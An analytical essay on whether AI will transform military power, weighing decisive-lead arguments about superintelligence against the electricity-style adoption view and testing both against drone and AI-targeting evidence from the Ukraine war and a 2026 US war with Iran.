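Much of the writing on AI governance is about that possibility. It often concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses them. The argument is that such systems would speed up research, including research on weapons and on AI itself, so a country with a slight lead would pull further ahead until its rivals could no longer defend themselves.

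Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he compared the military advantage from a short lead in superintelligence to the Coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Biddle disputes this reading of the Gulf War. He thinks the Coalition's technology was so effective only because the Iraqi army made serious mistakes. If Biddle is right, the Gulf War isn't evidence for Aschenbrenner's argument, though the argument could still hold if superintelligence opened a much wider gap than the one in 1991.

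*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states would fear that one of them might dominate the rest or lose control of its own AI, and that they could find either prospect unacceptable. It therefore calls for a new security regime.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), examines when such fears would be reasonable. It contrasts two cases. In the first, AI becomes gradually more useful as a country spends more on it. In the second, its capabilities jump once spending passes some threshold. The paper then considers a country that is permanently behind its rival in AI and must decide whether to attack the rival's AI programme or wait. If the rival's advantage grows gradually, the weaker country has little reason to attack, since it would lose the fight and could live with being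 behind. But waiting could be worse than fighting if the advantage might suddenly become decisive.

They give planning as an example of how a jump could happen. Some military moves look good at first but turn out badly several steps later, such as rearranging supply lines in a way that an enemy can exploit. A planner who can look only five steps ahead will miss a trap that closes at the sixth, and an opponent who can look seven steps ahead can set it. A modest increase in computing power could therefore bring a large advantage if it let one side see far enough ahead to find these traps.

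AI could also change military power by speeding up scientific research. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, while the United States was still bringing into service submarines designed to stay hidden for decades. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on hidden submarines for part of their nuclear deterrent. If a lead in AI let an enemy find them, it would threaten the weapons that these countries count on to prevent an attack. To use this science, the enemy would still have to build sensors and place them across large areas of ocean, and the other side might notice.

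Pruet and colleagues do not predict which case will prove true. The security officials and experts they interviewed often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared the problem of adoption to putting a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut.

#### Horowitz's doubts

Horowitz accepts that AI as good as thousands of tireless Einsteins would produce many breakthroughs, such as better batteries and aircraft that are harder to detect by radar. But he questions two assumptions behind the idea of a decisive lead: that AGI will arrive at a single moment, and that a technical breakthrough means a government has adopted it. He worries that American companies will lead the world in AI while budgeting and bureaucracy hold back the American government's use of it. China might benefit sooner even if it reaches the same level of AI later.

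Horowitz also doubts that a country would attack a rival to stop it from reaching AGI. The attacker would have to believe that AGI was a finish line, that reaching it second was worthless, and that it knew what to hit and when. It would also need to be almost certain that the rival's AI would cancel out the attacker's nuclear weapons. A government with even slight doubts would probably try to catch up instead of starting a war with a nuclear power. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a follower can be only months behind.

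Horowitz supports the first objection partly by noting that people keep changing what they count as AI. That is a good reason to expect arguments over the word "AGI", but it does not show that capabilities will grow smoothly. The objection about adoption is stronger, because many countries have had a military technology and failed to use it. Supporters of the decisive-lead argument could reply that very advanced AI would help with adoption too, by designing equipment and planning how to use it. But adoption would still depend on factories, test ranges and officers' agreement to change.

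Horowitz thinks a government that is unsure whether AI will be decisive has a reason to wait, while Pruet and colleagues think uncertainty about an imminent advantage can make preventive war attractive. A government's choice depends largely on how it weighs the risk of falling behind against the risk of nuclear retaliation.

### AI as the new electricity

Horowitz thinks AI is a general-purpose technology, so it is a mistake to look for the AI equivalent of the nuclear weapon or the stealth bomber. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, spreads to many uses and depends on complementary inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about four decades after the first practical dynamos, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories accordingly.

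Ding and Dafoe, then political scientists at Oxford, apply this history to war. They use the term general-purpose military transformation for the effects of a general-purpose technology on armed forces, and they identify three features:

- The effects are broad, because the technology improves many military activities.
- Some of the effects are indirect, because the technology also makes industry more productive.
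- The largest effects come after a long delay, because armed forces need new skills, complementary inventions and different organisations.

By the First World War, armed forces used electricity widely, for searchlights, signalling, firing guns, telegraphs and radio. Electrical instruments also let the crew of a dreadnought, the new type of battleship, aim all its heavy guns from one place. People had expected more dramatic uses. R. F. Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did much to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". But communications mattered far more than electrical weapons. Ding and Dafoe suspect that people now make a similar mistake when they concentrate on autonomous weapons and neglect AI's uses in logistics,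 intelligence and communications.

Electricity's indirect effect came through mass production. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes when the war began in 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Electricity helped make this possible, but so did heavy government spending and the conversion of other factories to war work.

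For example, armed forces were slow to make full use of radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but in 1914 the Royal Navy still had only a patchy global network. Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio into its operations, partly because senior officers feared losing authority over their own ships to people on land.

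#### Britain, Russia and the industrial base

Ding and Dafoe also propose an "industrial dependency hypothesis", which holds that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. The industry supplies the engineers, parts and experience that hundreds of different uses require. Horowitz had suggested in 2018 that AI might narrow the gap between leading and lagging armed forces, because commercial technology spreads quickly. Ding and Dafoe reply that obtaining a technology is much easier than using it throughout an army.

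They test this by comparing Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian army paid for electrical research, trained scientists and made some of the best electric mines in the world, and Russian forces jammed Japanese radio signals in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and it imported important parts that it could not replace when war cut off the supply. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from their poorly protected messages and captured 100,000 men. Britain had a much stronger electrical industry and became very good at radio intelligence.

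Ding and Dafoe use submarines to check whether Russia lagged simply because it was poorer or its armed forces were badly organised. Submarines had few civilian uses and needed a narrower set of skills. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. Russia did much better with submarines than with electricity, so these general weaknesses cannot easily explain all of its lag in electricity.

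The comparison is useful but imperfect, because submarines ran on electric batteries under water and so were partly an application of electricity. Russia also depended on Germany for submarine engines, which Ding and Dafoe take as another sign of its weak electrical industry. Comparing one pair of countries also cannot establish that the pattern is general. If it does hold for AI, a country will gain more from having many competent AI engineers with close links to its armed forces than from having the best researchers or the most advanced model. This directly challenges the idea that a short lead in frontier AI would be decisive.

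#### Why AI might spread faster

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, the period of preparation could last until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that adoption may be speeding up, and cite evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time than the last to raise productivity.

There are other reasons to expect a shorter delay. AI can use many existing computers and networks, and copying software costs very little, whereas electricity needed power stations, cables and new machines. By early 2026, according to Pruet and colleagues, about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models, little more than three years after the release of ChatGPT. They also note that general models are taking over tasks that once needed specialised systems, so armed forces may need fewer separate inventions. Unlike electric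 motors, AI can also do some of the work of adaptation, such as writing the software that connects it to an army's existing equipment.

None of this removes the kind of resistance that delayed the US Navy's adoption of radio. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, expects AI's effect on the military balance to depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as on the technology. But even a partial reduction in the delay would matter a great deal for defence planning. If AI took half as long as electricity, its largest military effects would begin in the early 2030s.

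## Where the positions part and what recent evidence shows

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began a long war between two large armies that both use many drones and precision weapons. In 2026 American forces used AI to help choose targets in a war with Iran. Believers in a new revolution and sceptics both cite these wars, but they disagree about whether countermeasures cancel the effect of the new weapons, whether armed forces have reorganised to use them, and which countries benefit.

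### Do countermeasures cancel the gains?

In a 2023 Military Times article, a short version of his *Foreign Affairs* essay *Back in the Trenches*, Biddle compared losses in Ukraine with those of the world wars. He found that armies had lost tanks faster before, although many people took the wrecked tanks in Ukraine as proof that the tank was obsolete.

| Army and period | Tanks lost, as a share of those held at the start |
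|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine, first year and a half of the war | More than 50% each |
| Germany, 1943 | 113% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80% |
| Britain, four days at Amiens, 1918 | 98% |

Biddle made a similar comparison for artillery. If artillery caused 85 per cent of Russian casualties, Ukraine had inflicted about eight casualties for every hundred rounds fired. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First, so it had risen by roughly 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year, even though drones were now finding targets for the guns. Biddle attributed the slow rise to armies adapting. Russia jammed the satellite signals that guided American rockets, and soldiers on both sides dispersed and hid. The longer essay added that some offensives in Ukraine had gained ground quickly and others had stalled, as in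 earlier wars.

The artillery figures are weaker evidence of steady change than they look. Two of the three date from before 1946, so they cannot show whether the later increase came gradually or suddenly.

*Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reached a similar conclusion from both sides' use of drones up to August 2023. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using live video from the drone's camera, could reach about six times as far as the best anti-tank missiles. But they usually disabled a tank without destroying it, and even large numbers of them had less firepower than an artillery barrage. Drones helped most by finding targets for artillery. Neither side kept an advantage for long, because most of the technology was commercial and the other side soon copied it.

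#### What has changed since 2023

Drones have since overtaken artillery as the main cause of casualties. Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded in September 2026 and attributed about 70 per cent of these casualties to drones, according to *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026). Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, puts the share at over 80 per cent, although drone units have only a fifth of the army's personnel. Biddle's measure of casualties per artillery round does not capture this change because it leaves out soldiers whom drones kill directly.

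These figures come only from Ukraine. Its defence ministry says it has video of every drone casualty, but Ukrainian units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as they can. Monthly totals also depend on how often Russia attacks. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* reports Ukraine's count for November 2026, but *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) links that autumn's losses to heavier Russian attacks before peace talks. Those attacks would have raised the totals even if drones had become no deadlier.

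Comparing tank losses has also become less useful. By September 2026, Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults because Ukrainian drones could find and hit them up to 20 kilometres from the front. Holding tanks back reduces losses, but it also gives up most of what they can do in an attack.

Russian infantry have adapted in ways that Biddle's theory would predict. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes groups of two to five soldiers creeping towards Ukrainian positions under sheets that hide their body heat. A command post watches them by drone and guides them by radio. Meanwhile, Russian artillery, glide bombs and drones attack Ukraine's drone pilots to push them back from the front. When the weather is bad enough to blind the remaining drones, more troops rush forward on motorbikes and buggies.

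Weather can make a large difference. When Russia attacked in fog on 13 November 2026, Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 437 soldiers, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). That is a drop of more than a third, but it still left hundreds of casualties in one day. Russia also uses only part of the modern system. Its infantry still hide and disperse, but they seldom attack together with tanks.

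Long-range drones can still be useful when air defences stop most of them. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December 2026 that his forces were shooting down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones, and called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* gives similar figures for Ukraine's own attacks, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended site, about ten arrive. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, the attack costs between $2 million and $12 million, which may be worth paying to damage a large refinery.

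#### How much of this is due to AI

Cheap drones with human pilots caused most of this change, but they are unreliable. RUSI estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones missed their targets in 2024. Jamming is one of the main causes, and AI can help by steering the drone for the last few hundred metres after it loses contact with its pilot.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by a former Army aviation officer, cites a CSIS estimate, similar to Joshi's, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. At the midpoints of those ranges, adding it to a $1,000 drone would cut the cost per drone that reaches its target from about $6,700 to about $1,700. However, reaching the target does not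 guarantee a useful hit, and Steckler notes that the strikes are still imprecise.

AI is therefore already making cheap drones more effective, but it isn't the only answer to jamming. Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which jamming can't affect. AI hasn't replaced the pilots either. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025, and every drone still needs at least one. Ukrainian officials think autonomous swarms are unlikely soon, according to IISS's *UAVs* (2026). One obstacle, according to GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, is that the most capable AI models would probably have to run on computers outside the drone, which requires a link that an enemy can jam. Smaller models can run on the drone but do less.

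#### Whether Ukraine is a special case

Drones may also matter more in Ukraine than they would elsewhere. Neither side controls the air, and both lost many of their best armoured units early in the war. An article in Foreign Affairs argues that small, cheap drones have been effective under these conditions because they support infantry who attack fixed defences with little help from aircraft. A better-equipped air force might destroy the drone crews, their depots and their factories.

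Zagorodnyuk (2026) replies in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that controlling the air at high altitude no longer means controlling it near the ground. Fighter aircraft can drive off other aircraft while thousands of small drones continue to fly below them. He cites Iran's drone attacks on American bases and Gulf states as evidence that the problem extends to rich countries with modern air forces. But these were long-range attacks on fixed sites, so they don't show that an army with control of the air couldn't advance.

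The war in Ukraine has still not properly tested Biddle's theory. Watling finds that Russia sends poorly trained infantry into attacks and fails to support them, while Ukraine doesn't have enough infantry to hold its line properly. A better test would be an attack by well-trained troops with tanks, artillery, air support and good defences against drones. Biddle's case would be stronger if these troops broke through a belt of drones with losses similar to those in successful attacks in past wars, and weaker if they repeatedly failed.

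### Have armed forces changed how they fight?

*The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (Daniels, December 2022) applied Krepinevich's four elements to AI in the United States and China. Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, found that the technology was advancing quickly but unevenly, and that both countries were developing military systems that used it. Neither had made much progress on new operational concepts, and neither had reorganised its forces around AI. Daniels concluded that no revolution was under way and that AI might bring only gradual change over the next decade or so.

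The first two elements have advanced the most since then. Daniels worried that AI systems were brittle outside the conditions they had trained for. This remains a problem for small drones, where the best object-detection models perform about 30 per cent worse on onboard computers than on laboratory machines. Language models have progressed much faster, and the Pentagon now uses them in military operations.

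The main example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources so that staff can find and rank targets. According to an American intelligence official cited by Steckler, computer vision raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. Yet the United States struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. If the official's figures are right, the speed of processing targets no longer limited the bombing.

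#### Concepts and organisation in the United States

Maven mostly speeds up work that headquarters already did. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is much more ambitious. It calls for an "AI-first" force and says that this will require reinventing how the military operates. It also created a board that meets monthly to waive rules that slow down AI, and it gave officials seven days to justify any refusal to share data. The Pentagon has made language models available to three million people, and more than a million have used them. These are real organisational changes, but they mainly concern office work, data and purchasing, and don't yet amount to a new kind of combat unit.

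Steckler identifies eight obstacles to going further: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, fitting new systems into units, and the need for human oversight. The Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones shows how several of these can combine. In Iraq in 2006, an experimental task force used drones and Apaches together, and its commander said this raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014, the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, mainly to extend what helicopter pilots could see. But the Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war, but the Army continued the programme until 2025.

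The Pentagon launched the Replicator programme in 2023 to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblade drones costing about $100,000 each, and units received them without new doctrine on how to use them. Krepinevich warned about this mistake, and money alone won't correct it.

#### Ukraine and China

Ukraine has gone much further, though with drones more than with AI. It created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, which reported hitting more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November 2026, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026*. Many brigades have their own workshops, where drone pilots help modify the drones. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve a new unmanned system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks. A network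 called Delta combines reports from drones, satellites, sound sensors and soldiers into a shared map, so crews can sometimes strike a target within minutes of finding it. Zagorodnyuk argues that these changes meet the criteria for an RMA, but says that most of the intelligence behind drone warfare is still human.

A few Ukrainian units have also developed a new concept for attacking. Watling describes operations that usually last five to ten days. The attackers first watch an area reaching up to 30 kilometres behind the contested ground, where the enemy keeps its guns and drone crews, and try to blind the enemy's sensors. They cut off supplies to the target sector, wear down the defenders' equipment, and pin the defenders in place. Troops move in to clear the ground only after these steps. Most of the Ukrainian army does not fight this way, and Watling stresses that the method isn't official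 doctrine. It also depends on combined arms, so Biddle could reasonably see it as the modern system applied over a larger area and a longer time.

Chinese strategists expect "informatized" warfare, which centres on controlling information, to be followed by "intelligentized" warfare, which is organised around AI. Daniels explains that some of these strategists want to use AI to gain an advantage in the "cognitive" domain, meaning an opponent's psychology and how it perceives information. In 2022 this was long-term thinking that had not changed how the Chinese military was organised. Steckler cites reports that China now trains soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", including how to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. This training suggests that China expects to fight an opponent that relies on AI. It is much weaker evidence that China has reorganised its own forces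 around AI, and China has not tested its ideas in war.

By Krepinevich's standard, Ukraine has made changes of all four kinds for drones, while the evidence for AI is still mostly about technology and systems. An army could provide evidence of the other two kinds by creating units that depend on AI, writing doctrine for them, and having them repeatedly beat conventional units in realistic exercises. Daniels suggested watching for new doctrine and for dependable ways of testing AI. The United States has moved in the opposite direction on testing. In May 2025, the Pentagon ordered cuts to its weapons-testing office of nearly 74 per cent of the staff and 80 per cent of the budget.

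### Who gains?

American writers in the 1990s expected the RMA to extend their country's lead. Scharre (2026) argues in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Losing the War of the Future* that drones and AI will reduce that lead. Cheap drones are available almost everywhere. Chinese AI models are only a few months behind American ones, partly because Chinese companies train them on the outputs of American models (distillation). Scharre therefore thinks the advantage will go to whichever military adopts AI first, wherever it was invented. He cites Biddle's finding that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were, on average, less than three years apart in technology.

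Scharre's main evidence is the war with Iran, which lasted from 28 February to 8 April 2026. The United States controlled the skies and carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, killed seven American service members, and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. One was a $300 million E-3 early-warning aircraft, and its loss left the United States with only 15. When Scharre wrote, Iran's government still held power and controlled shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

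Defending against these attacks was also expensive. The United States used about half of its Patriot missiles and 50 to 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors, which are designed to stop ballistic missiles. A Patriot costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times as much as a $35,000 Iranian Shahed drone. But this ratio could change quickly, because the new Merops interceptor costs around $15,000, less than half as much as the Shahed. By some estimates, though, a Shahed costs only $7,000, in which case even the Merops would cost about twice as much as its target.

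The war supports Scharre's claim that weaker countries can now do more damage to American forces, but it provides less evidence about AI. Missiles hit the E-3 and the five refuelling aircraft that Scharre lists, and Iran's success did not depend on advanced AI. The United States was the side using language models to plan its strikes. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes that strategic air power failed again even with AI's help. His conclusion fits Gray's warning that better methods of fighting may not produce the political result a government wants, but it doesn't show that AI made the air campaign less effective.

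#### The case for industry

Ding and Dafoe's industrial dependency hypothesis predicts that countries with strong civilian industries will gain the most, and drone production gives it some support. Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, while the US Army was buying 50,000. The United States has a far larger economy but lacks the right factories. Chinese companies make 90 per cent of the drones in the American commercial market and more than 80 per cent of those sold worldwide. They also supply many of the motors and batteries that other countries use, and even Ukraine still depends on Chinese parts. One manufacturer told Steckler that building components without Chinese parts could cost a hundred times as much.

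Industry can also help a large country catch up. The newest American attack drone, LUCAS, is a copy of the Shahed. A small company won a $30 million contract for it in the summer of 2025, and American forces used it against Iran less than a year later. The spread of simple designs thus helps strong countries as well as weak ones, although the United States has not yet shown it can make such drones in the numbers Ukraine does.

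Scharre and the supporters of the industrial view agree more than they seem to. Scharre compares computing power to the factories of the industrial age and wants to limit China's access to advanced chips, because a country needs many of them to use AI on a large scale. A rival that copies a model through distillation still needs data centres to run it on that scale. Two countries with similar AI models might therefore have very different military power.

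Both views could be right about different kinds of advantage. Iran could impose heavy costs on the United States with a modest drone industry, but it couldn't stop American aircraft from bombing it. The balance may change as drones get better sensors, chips and software. Scharre's levelling effect will have lasted if countries like Iran can still make effective drones once their opponents have large stocks of cheap interceptors. The advantage should return to countries with strong electronics and AI industries if effective drones come to need advanced chips and large software teams, and China may then benefit at least as much as the United States.
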